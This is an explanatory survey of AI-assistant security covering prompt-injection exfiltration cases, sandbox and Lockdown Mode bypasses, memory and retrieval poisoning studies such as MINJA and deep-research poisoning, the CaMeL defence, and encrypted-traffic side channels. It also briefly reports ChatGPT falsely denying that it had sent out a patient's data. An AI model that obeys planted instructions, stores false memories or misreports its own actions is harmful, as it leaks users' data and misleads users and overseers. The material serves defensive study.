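In February 2026 OpenAI introduced a setting for organisations that tries to block in advance the routes by which data could leak out. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who helped to popularise the term "prompt injection", explains the idea behind it in *OpenAI Help*. He argues that an assistant can leak data when it has three things at once: private information, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send something out. Removing any one of them stops the theft, and he thinks the third is the easiest to remove without making the assistant much less useful.

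Lockdown Mode removes the third. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that browsing uses stored copies of web pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. The setting also turns off features including Deep Research, agent mode, live connections to other services and file downloads. Ordinary software enforces these limits, so an attacker can't bypass them by giving the model malicious instructions. OpenAI extended the setting to personal accounts in June.

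Lockdown Mode protects the privacy of a conversation, but it does not stop injections from reaching the model. According to a help page that Willison quotes, an instruction in a stored web page or an uploaded file can still make ChatGPT's answer wrong.

Lockdown Mode also removes much of what makes the newer ChatGPT useful, and OpenAI says most people don't need it. Willison infers that the default settings do not reliably protect against a determined attacker. That seems fair, because OpenAI now attaches an "Elevated Risk" label to some network features and says that the industry's safeguards do not yet fully address the risks. Administrators can leave chosen apps switched on in Lockdown Mode, and an app that can send messages would presumably give an attacker another way to get data out.

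Check Point then found a way to open a window that OpenAI had not blocked. ChatGPT can display a preview of a web page written in a conversation. The page runs inside a sandbox, a set of nested frames with limited permissions, and OpenAI had blocked the page's own attempts to open new windows. But the sandbox still allowed popups to open outside it, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026). The researchers' page created another frame inside itself, where OpenAI's block did not apply, and that frame could open a popup free of the sandbox's restrictions.

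The attack worked only if the user chatted with a rigged custom GPT, according to Clubic's *Même avec son mode de verrouillage activé, ChatGPT laissait fuiter des conversations*. In ChatGPT Classic, the older desktop application, the popup opened without a click and the user's messages went to the attacker's server. The popup could also show a fake update containing malware, but the user would have had to click the download. OpenAI removed the two permissions on 18 September 2026, and the researchers confirmed their method no longer worked. No victims have been reported.

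### Faults that any website could have

The popup permissions were a mistake in ordinary web software, and engineers could fix it completely without retraining any model. The attack also relied on a language model, because the rigged GPT had to make ChatGPT write the attacker's page.

*A Shared ChatGPT Link Could Run Attacker Code in Your Session* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a flaw that did not depend on misleading the model. Researchers at the security firm Parameter made a ChatGPT conversation containing a web page preview and an interactive graph, then shared it through a public link. To draw the graph, ChatGPT loaded a mathematics library into its main page, and the library accepted messages about its on-screen keyboard without checking where they came from. The preview could therefore send the library a message containing code for a new frame, which the browser treated as part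 of ChatGPT's own site.

The victim opened the link and, in the most reliable version, clicked once on the preview. The attacker's code could then do anything the victim could do on the ChatGPT website, including reading private chats. Parameter tested the attack between separate accounts and reports no use against real people. It told OpenAI about the flaw on 18 October 2026. OpenAI put the flaw in its most serious category and fixed it within eight days.

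The table separates the two kinds of fault in each case.

| Case | What the model did | What the ordinary software allowed |
|---|---|---|
| ShadowLeak | Followed instructions in a stranger's email | Visits to any web address |
| ZombieAgent | Followed instructions in a stranger's email | Visits to the attacker's links, if unaltered |
| Hidden channel | Followed a harmful prompt from the user or a GPT's builder | Domain name lookups from an isolated container |
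| Lockdown Mode bypass | Produced the attacker's web page | Popups that escaped the sandbox |
| Shared link | Nothing wrong | Messages from any sender, with code inside |

OpenAI fixed the faults in the right-hand column fairly quickly. Those in the middle column remain in some form, so the next oversight in the ordinary software can become another leak. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had an old-fashioned injection flaw like the faults in the right-hand column. According to The Hacker News, an attacker could put commands into the name of a branch, a parallel version of a software project, and Codex's container would run them. Programmers have known for decades how to handle such input safely, and OpenAI repaired the flaw in February 2026.

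There are no known victims, but ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent left no trace on the user's own computer, so a victim might never have noticed. Criminals have meanwhile found easier methods. TechRadar's *Hackers host fake ChatGPT model on its official website* describes a custom GPT named "Plus 5.6", which answered every message with a notice about limited availability and directions to a "backup" site. The GPT followed its builder's instructions correctly, and the attack worked by misleading people: the site persuaded visitors to run a malicious command on their own computers. Huntress, the security company that found it, responded to at least 40 incidents.

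### The same pattern in Microsoft's assistants

In June 2025 Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. The attacker sent an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, the assistant could retrieve the email and follow those instructions, which were to put company data into the address of an image. The employee's own software then sent the data to the attacker by fetching the image. Radware contrasts EchoLeak with ShadowLeak, in which the data left from the provider's computers. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had not affected any customers.

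Reprompt, an attack that the security company Varonis published in January 2026, began with a link to Microsoft's genuine Copilot site. After one click, Copilot ran a prompt contained in the link as though the user had typed it. The Hacker News explains that Copilot's protection against leaks checked only the first request, so the prompt told Copilot to do everything twice. The attacker's server then sent further instructions, which could include summarizing files the user had opened that day. The leak could continue after the user closed the chat. Microsoft has fixed the flaw, which did not affect business customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot. The report describes only a hypothetical victim, and lists related injection flaws in products from Google, Anthropic, Slack and Notion.

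### Will there be a cure?

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre wrote in August 2023 that prompt injection "may simply be an inherent issue with LLM technology". In December 2025 it warned that the problem may never be fixed completely, as similar attacks on databases can be, and advised developers to concentrate on limiting the damage. That month, in a post about its Atlas browser, OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams and social engineering and said it was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

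Other researchers build restrictions around the model instead of trying to make it resist hidden instructions. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents a system called CaMeL that uses two models. The first writes a short program for the task based on the user's request, without seeing any outside content. The second reads the outside content, but it has no tools and only supplies values that the program needs. An ordinary interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from, and checks each action against written policies before carrying it out.

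Suppose the user asks the assistant to find the date that the landlord proposes for the boiler repair and to send it to a flatmate. The program finds the email, extracts a date and sends the date to the flatmate. If the email also contains an order to forward the whole mailbox, no such step appears in the program, because

program = F(request)

and the email is not among the inputs to F. The email only fills a slot, like the customer's name in a parameterised query. It could still try to fill the slot with something harmful. If the program took the flatmate's address from the email as well, an attacker could substitute another address. The interpreter's record would show that the address came from an untrusted source, and a policy could then block the message or ask the user.

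Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks for agents. CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks with a proof of security, while a system with no defence completed 84 per cent. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens. A bank might accept this trade-off for the added security, but a company whose rivals offer a faster and more capable assistant may not.

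The proof covers only what the policies cover, and someone has to write those policies for every tool. CaMeL does not stop an email from giving a false date or making a summary misleading. It also works poorly when the right action depends on the outside content, as in the request to do whatever the landlord asks, because the first model can't plan for an email it is not allowed to see. It would not have helped with a malicious prompt that the user had pasted in, because CaMeL trusts the user's request.

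CaMeL also has to ask the user for permission in doubtful cases, which protects the user only if the prompt describes the real action. The Hacker News mentions an attack called Lies-in-the-Loop, which forges confirmation prompts so that the user approves malicious code. The attack affected Anthropic's Claude Code and a Microsoft coding assistant.

Most products still rely on models that usually resist hidden instructions, and developers publish how often they do. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) reports tests against an attacker who adapts and tries again. In coding tasks, no attack succeeded. In tasks where the model operated a computer through its screen, reasoning at length and without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. With 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded at least once in 78.6 per cent of scenarios, or 57.1 per cent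 with the extra safeguards.

If every attempt had had the same 17.8 per cent chance, the attacker would have passed 98 per cent after 20 attempts:

1 − (1 − 0.178)²⁰ ≈ 0.98

The lower figure after 200 attempts means that the successes were concentrated in some scenarios, while the attacks failed in others. Newer models have replaced Opus 4.6, and a developer's tests of its own product are hard to compare with another developer's. Still, the gap between coding and operating a screen shows that a single score is a poor measure of a model's resistance.

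A low success rate is also less reassuring for email than it sounds. If an injection works on one mailbox in a thousand, an attacker who sends it to 100,000 people can expect to get into 100. CaMeL's guarantee doesn't weaken as the number of attempts grows, which is the main argument for accepting its drawbacks. The NCSC's view and CaMeL's design are closer than they first appear, because CaMeL doesn't make the model immune to injection either. It is designed on the assumption that an attacker will mislead the model that reads the email, and it limits what can happen next.

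### Is this weakness inherited or new?

A product built on a language model inherits this weakness from the model. As with the older weaknesses, its maker can't remove it with a better system prompt or a filter. The list of affected companies suggests that changing model suppliers doesn't help much.

Injection differs from older attacks on machine learning, such as adversarial examples, which make a model misclassify its input. A model could understand an injected email perfectly and still forward the mailbox, because the email does say to forward it. The failure is in deciding whose instructions to follow. Spam filters and image classifiers didn't have this problem because they only classified their input, so a spammer could get a message past a filter but couldn't make the filter forward the inbox.

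The problem arose when developers trained models to follow instructions in ordinary language and then gave them other people's text to read. Chatbot developers inherit it, though it is fairly new in machine learning. Telephone engineers faced a similar problem much earlier. Older networks carried control tones on the same line as callers' voices, and people learned to make free calls by playing the right tone into the phone. The telephone companies eventually moved the control signals to a separate channel. CaMeL similarly separates the plan of a task from the text being read, but the model that reads an email still receives its instructions and the email's text in the same input.

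## False facts planted in an assistant's memory and search results

An instruction hidden in an email usually causes harm while the assistant is handling that email. But many assistants keep notes between conversations, and a false statement that gets into those notes can affect answers weeks later. A false comment on a public forum can similarly mislead an assistant that searches the web. In both cases the attacker changes what the model reads without changing its parameters.

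### How planted text changes an answer

Some assistants, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, remember a list of short facts about the user. Others keep whole records of past tasks, each with the request and the steps the agent took. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, describe how agents commonly use such records. When a request arrives, the program compares it with the stored requests, picks a fixed number of the most similar, and puts their records into the context as examples to follow. The agents they tested used three to five records. Retrieval from a collection of documents works much the same way, with passages in place of past tasks. The comparison usually relies on embeddings, the lists of numbers that voice identification also uses.

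The model then draws its reply from

p_θ(reply | request, top k records from M)

where M is the memory or the document collection. Poisoned training text changes θ. An attacker who adds a record to M leaves θ alone, but can get a similar result if the record is among the top k whenever its subject comes up. As with a backdoor, unrelated requests show nothing wrong. The attack takes effect without any retraining, which makes it faster than poisoning a training set. It is also easier to undo, because someone who finds the record can delete it.

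### A travel page and a cancelled flight

*Beyond Prompt Injection*, a post by Faizan for the security company Forcepoint, traces one false memory from start to finish. A company has an assistant that can browse the web and remembers booking instructions. An attacker publishes a page designed to rank well in searches for emergency travel advice. People who open the page see a warning about heavy rain, but hidden text near the bottom names ABC Travel Support as the official emergency booking provider and includes a request to recommend it in future.

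The assistant's browser tool downloads the whole page. Language models handle raw web code badly, so a separate program extracts the text, including the hidden part, and passes it to the model as one plain passage, with no sign of which lines a person would have seen. The assistant saves the claim about the provider as a useful fact. A month later, the user writes that a flight has been cancelled and asks what to do. The assistant retrieves the note and recommends the attacker's company. A filter that checked only the user's message would find nothing suspicious.

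Faizan calls the example a concept. The demonstration is a short program that imitates an agent with pattern-matching rules and contains no language model. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reported that the attack had already worked against ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot, but the Forcepoint post describes no test on any of them. In separate research called ZombieAgent, Radware did plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory through a shared file.

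### MINJA: false records from ordinary questions

MINJA, an attack by Dong and colleagues, requires only an ordinary account on an agent whose users share one memory. Suppose an attacker wants a hospital's agent to answer questions about patient A with patient B's records. The attacker asks a normal question about A and adds a claim that A's data is now in B's file. The agent accepts the claim, reasons from it, and saves the question and its reasoning to the shared memory.

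The attacker then asks again with part of the claim removed. The agent retrieves the earlier record as an example and copies its reasoning, so it needs less prompting. After four or five rounds, the claim is gone. The memory now contains an ordinary question about A, followed by reasoning that begins by switching to B. Removing the claim also makes the record easier to retrieve, because the search compares questions and a doctor's question won't mention moved files.

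The table shows averages for each setting. The third column gives the percentage of the attacker's questions that produced the false reasoning, and the last column gives the same percentage for later questions from other users.

| Agent and model | Task | Attacker's questions | Later questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health records, GPT-4 | Swap one patient for another | 95.6 | 57.0 |
| Health records, GPT-4 | Swap one medication for another | 98.5 | 90.0 |
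| Shopping, GPT-4 | Swap one product for another | 96.3 | 77.4 |
| Shopping, GPT-4o | Swap one product for another | 99.3 | 98.9 |
| Question answering, GPT-4 | Give a wrong multiple-choice answer | 100 | 68.9 |
| Question answering, GPT-4o | Give a wrong multiple-choice answer | 100 | 68.9 |

Other accounts often summarise these results as over 95 per cent for injection and over 70 per cent for the attack. The injection figure holds in all six settings. The attack averaged 76.8 per cent overall but exceeded 70 per cent in only three settings.

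Shared memory is a large assumption. It is realistic for a specialist agent that a whole hospital or company uses, but a personal assistant normally keeps each user's memories separate. Dong and colleagues cite ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting as an example of sharing, but that setting lets OpenAI train on a user's conversations and doesn't put one person's memories into another's chat. They suggest that an attacker could hijack a user's account when memories are separate, which is much harder than asking questions.

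### When the memory already holds correct records

In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) argue that MINJA's success rates came from idealised conditions. They repeated the patient-swapping attack on a health-record agent, trying 50 wordings of the false claim on one pair of patients. The agent's memory was either empty or held six genuine records, two of them about the targeted patient.

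The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded. In the last two rows the attacker had planted four records instead of two.

| Memory before the attack | Records retrieved | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 62 | 53 |
| Six genuine records | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Six genuine records | 5 | 20 | 13 |
| Six genuine records | 10 | 38 | 27 |

Two correct records about the patient were enough to keep most of the false ones out of the three retrieval places, at least with GPT-4o-mini. Llama usually received the false material but still followed the correct examples. Retrieving more records made the attack work again. With six genuine records and four planted ones, an agent that retrieves ten could be reading its entire memory, so the 38 per cent is close to a worst case for that test.

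The evidence from Sunil and colleagues only partly supports their conclusion that a real hospital system, with far more records, would be very hard to attack. The memory wasn't empty in MINJA's original tests on health records either, because the agent also received 50 genuine questions from other users. But none of those questions concerned the victim, and the January study shows that a few correct records about the same patient can make a large difference. The January study also used a weaker attack, with two to four planted records, whereas Dong and colleagues started from 15 different questions. It measured similarity by counting the letters that differ between two questions, which favours records that name only the right patient.

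Dong and colleagues had found that unrelated records could weaken an attack. When they raised the number of genuine questions from 25 to 100, the success rate of the patient swap fell from 69 to 31 per cent, but that of the shopping attack stayed at about 98 per cent. So the risk depends on how many good records could fill the same k places, and a patient nobody has asked about yet is probably the easiest target.

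*MemPoison* (2026), a comparison of ten agents, found that memories stored as intact passages were the most vulnerable. Summarising the passages weakened the planted text somewhat, and breaking them into separate facts made the agents even more resistant. Text that arrived through a tool or from another agent corrupted memories more often than text typed by a user. This makes the route in Forcepoint's example more worrying than MINJA's, but the published attacks through web pages have also had limits. According to *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), one worked only if the agent stored the same text hundreds of times, which a simple check for duplicates would prevent.

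*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports that saving and retrieving more information helps agents with long tasks but also makes them more likely to store planted text and retrieve it later.

### Companies that plant recommendations

Memory poisoning is already used outside research, and the people known to be doing it are marketers. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic over 60 days, and in February reported 50 different prompts that tried to plant a recommendation in an assistant's memory. The prompts came from 31 real businesses, including one that sold security products, in fields such as health, finance and legal services.

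Most of the major assistants accept links that open a chat with a request already filled in. The companies put such links behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Besides asking for a summary, the request included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source and, in the most aggressive cases, whole passages of advertising. As in the Reprompt attack on Copilot, the assistant receives the request as if the user had typed it, so separating the user's instructions from outside text would not help. Free software produces these buttons for any website, and its promoters call it a growth hack.

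Microsoft counted attempts but did not report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the instruction, or whether anyone received a different recommendation as a result. It said the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviours reported earlier no longer worked in Copilot. The review would also have missed any button whose link never appeared in an email.

IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* gives a calmer assessment from David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the technology company Conscia. He says that attackers don't yet use the technique broadly and that security researchers are still the main people demonstrating it. This is compatible with Microsoft's report if "attackers" means criminals. But it is one specialist's judgement, without a count to support it, and a false memory leaves no malware or stolen password for an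 investigator to find. The evidence shows that companies try to plant recommendations, but not how often they succeed or whether criminals have stayed away.

### Comments that reach the answers of search agents

Research on poisoned retrieval began with closed collections of documents. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) showed that five planted texts per question, in a database of millions, could produce the attacker's answer 90 per cent of the time. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) needed only one text per question. A large database offers little protection because the model reads only the few passages that the search selects. In these tests, however, the attacker can already add documents to the database and knows which question to target.

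In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) of Cornell Tech asked whether a stranger could plant false facts for an agent to find on the open web. Deep-research agents break a question into many searches, which an attacker can't predict. The team gave three open systems 176 questions on 11 topics, and between 17 and 23 per cent of the pages retrieved came from sites that anyone can write on, such as Reddit and Wikipedia. The same few pages also kept appearing in the results. One system retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a product comparison. An attacker can therefore add a comment to a page that already turns up in most of the searches, without having to guess what they are.

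The researchers didn't post anything. They intercepted the search results and added their text before the agent received them. In one test, a 12-word recommendation for an invented restaurant, attached to the preview of a Reddit thread, led an agent to recommend the restaurant to someone looking for Mexican food near Austin. The chance of such a mention has two parts:

P(mention) = P(altered text returned) × P(mention | altered text returned)

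With one altered page and about 13 added words, the agent received the planted text in 57 to 76 per cent of runs. When it did, it mentioned the invented product in 38 to 51 per cent of reports. The overall rate is therefore between about 22 and 39 per cent. The paper's abstract applies the 38 to 51 per cent to all reports, which makes the attack sound stronger than the detailed description does. Among runs where the agent received the text, altering several pages raised the rate of mentions to as much as 62 per cent. When agents read whole threads instead of previews, the planted text made up at most 4 per cent of what they read, and the rate was still 30 to 53 per cent.

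Zhang and colleagues couldn't run the attack on OpenAI's or Google's deep-research products without altering real web pages, so they counted the products' citations instead. About 12 per cent of Gemini's citations pointed to user-written pages, compared with 0.4 per cent of OpenAI's, according to Begeek's *Une simple phrase sur Reddit peut faire dérailler une recherche avec l'IA*. The gap suggests that OpenAI's product is much less exposed to this method, although an agent may also use pages that it doesn't cite.

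Companies are already trying to manipulate AI search results. Koebler (2026), in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, reported that sellers of peptides had been spamming a Reddit forum for biohackers. The moderators of a forum on medical supplements also realised that it was a target and changed how they moderated it. Zhang and colleagues then tested 460 risky questions about supplements and found that one altered page led agents to recommend a made-up compound 10 per cent of the time. That is well below the rate for restaurants and apps, but a bad supplement recommendation can do more harm.

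In October, another group did plant text on the live web. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, reports that four AI search tools cited an invented concept within a week of the posts, while attempts on other topics mostly failed. An invented concept has no genuine pages to compete with, so a search for it can return little except the planted text. Genuine pages can protect other topics, much as correct records protected Sunil's patient.

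### Propaganda written for chatbots

Governments can use the same methods. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a website that was presented as an American think tank's but had been created by an advertising firm. The Israeli government paid the firm nearly a million dollars through subcontracts. In nine days the site published a hundred reports totalling more than half a million words. The Guardian called it an effort to "prime chatbots to make pro-Israel arguments".

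Those who think such campaigns work point out that the text can enter a chatbot through search results or training data. If it becomes training data, the model may repeat the claim without a source that anyone could check. Anika Collier Navaroli, who wrote the column, considers this loss of sources especially dangerous for journalists. Chatbots' political answers seem open to outside influence, since Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which around 30 per cent of the citations in such answers went to user-written content.

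Spending money and publishing reports doesn't prove that the campaign influenced chatbots. The column gives no measurement of a chatbot's answers before and after the campaign. Developers discard much of the web text they collect, so published reports may not reach the training data. A hundred new pages about a conflict that thousands of news organisations cover also face far more competition than a page about an invented restaurant. Most of the topics in the October test failed. A campaign would have a better chance with a narrow claim that nobody else has written about.

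A fair test would ask several chatbots the same questions before and after such a site appears, and would separate answers that repeat the site's claims from answers that cite it to rebut them. Without such a test, there is good evidence that someone tried to influence chatbots in the think-tank case, but only weak evidence that the attempt worked.

### Checking what an assistant remembers

Most proposed defences begin by recording where each memory came from. Faizan suggests storing its source, its date and whether the user confirmed it, so that the assistant trusts a claim from an unknown web page less than one from the company's handbook. CaMeL keeps a similar record for the values in an agent's program. Kasabji adds that unverified memories should expire. A recorded source would have exposed the travel page, but it helps less with the "Summarize with AI" buttons, because their instructions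 seem to come from the user.

The program can also ask the user before it saves anything. This works best if the question names the source, as in "A web page you visited says that ABC Travel Support is your emergency provider. Save this?" Even then, a new employee may not know the right answer, and people tire of frequent questions.

A contradiction check compares a new memory with the old ones. If an old memory names the company's real travel provider, the program can hold a conflicting claim for review. The check does nothing when there is no earlier entry, and if the false claim arrives first, the check will flag the true one.

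Faizan combines these checks into a risk score, which also rises when the text is meant to influence future behaviour or introduces an unfamiliar contact. The demonstration's rules are crude, and would block an unconfirmed note merely for containing "booking" but pass a false claim that avoided the listed words. Using a language model as the judge isn't clearly better. When Sunil and colleagues tried a defence based partly on a model's own assessment, GPT-4o-mini rejected all 23 candidate memories, including genuine ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 82, of which 54 were poisoned, and gave each a perfect trust score.

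For web search, the equivalent defence is to rank sources by reliability or exclude some of them. Dropping all user-written pages stopped the Cornell attack but made the reports worse, since forums are often where people describe what a product is like to use. Zhang and colleagues also tried to detect planted text in the agents' inputs and outputs, but couldn't do so reliably. Detectors of machine-written text failed partly because the planted sentences could be more fluent than real comments, Begeek reports. Moderators also struggle to spot a few planted words in an otherwise normal comment. Antipov (2026) reports in *Как обмануть ChatGPT короткой фразой c Reddit?* that Reddit says it has long fought spam and coordinated campaigns, and may ask the owners of suspicious automated accounts to prove that they are human. That check wouldn't stop a salesperson who types the comment by hand.

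Users can look at what an assistant has saved to its memory. Copilot lists saved memories in its settings, where users can delete single entries or turn the feature off, and Microsoft says that most assistants offer something similar. This is an advantage over poisoned parameters, but few people check, and those who do may see nothing wrong with a line that calls a website a trusted source. Microsoft also recommends asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation and give references. The references are worth checking, but the explanation is less reliable. In Check Point's test, for example, ChatGPT wrongly denied having sent out a patient's data.

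Some false memories will get past all of this, so Kasabji advises requiring a person's approval for payments, contracts and other actions that can't be reversed. In the travel example, the assistant would still recommend the fake company, but it couldn't pay that company without approval.

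## What encrypted chat traffic reveals and what a message can cost

Someone on the same Wi-Fi network as a chatbot user may be able to work out what the conversation is about without sending the chatbot anything. Most chat products stream the reply, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model generates it, so that users can start reading at once. Encryption hides the words but not the size of each piece or when it arrives, so an eavesdropper gets a long series of sizes and times that depend on the text of the reply.

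McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, give the rule for size under TLS, the usual encryption on the web:

size(encrypted) = size(text) + C

where C is a small constant. Timing also depends on the text, partly because of a shortcut called speculative decoding. A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them together, so predictable text arrives in quick bursts and surprising text more slowly. Soleimani, Jia and colleagues (2025) describe how such shortcuts can reveal information about encrypted prompts and replies.

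### Reading a reply from the lengths of its tokens

Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, recovered text from sizes alone. In ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, each message to the user's device contained the whole reply so far. If |mᵢ| is the size of message i, the length of the newest token is

tᵢ = |mᵢ| − |mᵢ₋₁|

The reply "I need more details about your rash." has token lengths of 1, 5, 5, 8, 6, 5, 5 and 1, counting the space before the word that most tokens include. Many other sentences have the same pattern. The researchers counted at least 880 English nouns with four letters and 905 with five, so a sentence with one missing noun of each length has nearly 800,000 possible completions.

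Most of those completions are unlikely, and a language model can rank them. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of T5, an open model, to translate lengths into English. One guessed the opening sentence, and the other guessed each later sentence using the previous guess as context. They trained both on GPT-4's replies from a public dataset, which taught the models the assistant's stock phrases. A version trained on ordinary web text succeeded only 5 per cent of the time.

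The table shows how often the attack recovered the topic. The ranges for captured traffic depend on whether the service was grouping tokens at the time.

| Test | Topic recovered |
|---|---|
| Opening sentence, exact token lengths | 53% |
| Whole reply, exact token lengths | 38% |
| Opening sentence, topics unlike the training data | 28% |
| Captured traffic, custom GPTs in ChatGPT | 50–53% |
| Captured traffic, ChatGPT in a browser | 36–38% |
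| Captured traffic, Copilot in a browser | 30–41% |
| Captured traffic, OpenAI's API | 18% |

The attack accurately reconstructed 27 per cent of responses, according to the paper's abstract, but that figure covers only opening sentences. For whole replies it was about 9 per cent. The test for recovering a topic was also lenient. One reconstruction counted as a success even though it changed a sentence about alcohol's effect on the liver into one about its effect on sleep. An eavesdropper would have learned roughly what the person was discussing but could not have relied on the details.

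An early version of the paper listed 11 of 16 services as vulnerable and three more as possibly vulnerable. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that also hosts AI models, responded by adding a string of random length to each streamed token. Other providers later padded or grouped their tokens too. *SkillWatermark* (2026) describes the original attack as ineffective under current conditions, but adds that a newer method, *NetEcho* (2025), can still reconstruct some text in fields with a structured vocabulary, such as medicine and law. *NetEcho* reports that users' prompts are harder to recover than the replies.

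### Recognising one topic among thousands

McDonald and Bar Or, who work at Microsoft, tried to recognise the topic of an encrypted chat without recovering any words. They chose the legality of money laundering as the topic and wrote 100 versions of a question about it with a language model's help. They sent each version 100 times to 28 commercial models, along with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the encrypted replies and tested them on versions of the question left out of training.

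Their main score averages precision, the share of flagged chats that concern the topic, over all levels of detection. A perfect classifier scores 100 and guessing scores about 50. The best classifier scored above 98 for 12 of the 28 models (the paper's text gives 17, but its results show 12). Sizes usually revealed much more than timing. For Mistral Large, the score was 100 using sizes alone and 64 using timing alone.

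The researchers also estimated precision for a network where only one chat in about 10,000 concerns the topic. The table shows some of the results. The last two columns are for an eavesdropper who sets the classifier to catch 20 or 50 per cent of the relevant chats.

| Model | Score | Tokens per message | Precision at 20% detection | Precision at 50% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 100.0 | 1.0 | 100% | 100% |
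| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 98.6 | 1.0 | 100% | 100% |
| o1-mini (OpenAI) | 98.9 | 1.0 | 100% | 10.5% |
| Qwen2.5 Plus (Alibaba) | 99.1 | 4.4 | 100% | 10.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic) | 91.2 | 6.0 | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (Google) | 83.5 | 55.3 | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Despite a score of 91, an eavesdropper on Claude 3 Haiku who detected 20 per cent of the target chats would be wrong about 99 of every 100 chats they flagged.

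### How often a flagged chat is sensitive

Precision falls so sharply because sensitive chats are rare. Suppose one chat in 10,000 is sensitive, and a classifier catches 90 per cent of sensitive chats but also flags 0.1 per cent of the others. Among 10,000 chats it flags 0.9 sensitive ones on average and about ten harmless ones, so the share of flagged chats that are sensitive is

0.9 / (0.9 + 10) ≈ 0.08

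or about one in 12. The result depends mostly on the rate of false alarms.

| False alarms among harmless chats | Flagged chats that are sensitive |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 112 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 12 |
| 0.01% | about 1 in 2 |
| 0.001% | 9 in 10 |

A precision of 100 per cent therefore requires almost no false alarms among millions of chats, and the experiment had only 11,716 harmless questions. Even if the researchers had tested a classifier on all of them without a false alarm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 11,716, or 0.026 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. At 20 per cent detection, that rate would give

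0.2 / (0.2 + 2.6) ≈ 0.07

so the real precision might be anywhere from 7 to 100 per cent. The drop to 10.5 per cent for o1-mini is what a single false alarm among about 2,340 harmless questions would produce. McDonald and Bar Or acknowledge that they are extrapolating and advise a conservative reading.

The experiment was also easier than real surveillance because it covered one narrow topic. Many of the 100 versions were yes-or-no questions with nearly the same answer. The sample of Quora questions covered all kinds of subjects, so it probably included few questions about banking law, which would be harder to distinguish from the target.

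But an eavesdropper can watch the same person repeatedly. In the example with 0.1 per cent false alarms, a flag is 900 times as likely on a sensitive chat as on a harmless one. If two chats by one person are either both sensitive or both harmless, and the classifier's errors are independent, a second flag raises the probability that the chats are sensitive from 8 to about 99 per cent. However, the errors often won't be independent. A law student who asks about bank regulation every evening could trigger the same false alarm each time.

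### Padding, batching and decoy packets

McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences. Random padding adds characters to each message to disguise its length, batching sends several tokens together, and packet injection adds fake messages between the real ones. The table gives their results for GPT-4o mini, which they featured because it was highly vulnerable and the defences helped it less than they helped other models. They measured padding on Microsoft's live service and simulated the other two on recorded traffic.

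| Defence | Score before | Score after | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5 | 92.9 | Slightly more data |
| Batches of five tokens | 98.2 | 94.8 | Text arrives in jumps |
| Packet injection | 98.1 | 93.3 | Two to three times the traffic |

Random padding does not change the timing, and its effect on size partly averages out over a long reply. If a provider adds a random 0 to 15 characters to each token, an eavesdropper learns little from a single length. But over 400 tokens, the average padding typically varies by only about 0.2 characters from one reply to the next, so a difference of one character in average token length between two kinds of reply would still be visible.

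The delay from batching depends on how fast the model generates text. At 50 tokens a second, a batch of five appears every tenth of a second, which few readers would mind. A batch of 55, roughly Gemini's size in the test, takes just over a second. Sending a 500-token reply all at once would make the reader wait ten seconds. Larger batches don't guarantee safety, since Qwen2.5 Plus sent more than four tokens at a time and was still among the most exposed models. Padding every message to the same size and sending at a fixed rate would hide much more, but would use more bandwidth and slow the reply.

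The scores that remain after padding overstate the practical risk. Microsoft's version of GPT-4o mini scored 93.4 in the main test, about the same as with padding. Yet when the main test's classifier was set to detect 20 per cent of target conversations, an estimated 1.5 per cent of the conversations it flagged were correct. McDonald and Bar Or judge that padding probably removes the practical risk from current methods, though better classifiers could change this.

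The researchers began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI fixed the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while some other companies declined or never replied. OpenAI now pads streamed replies by default. Developers who trust the network can switch padding off to save bandwidth, according to OpenAI's documentation, *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*.

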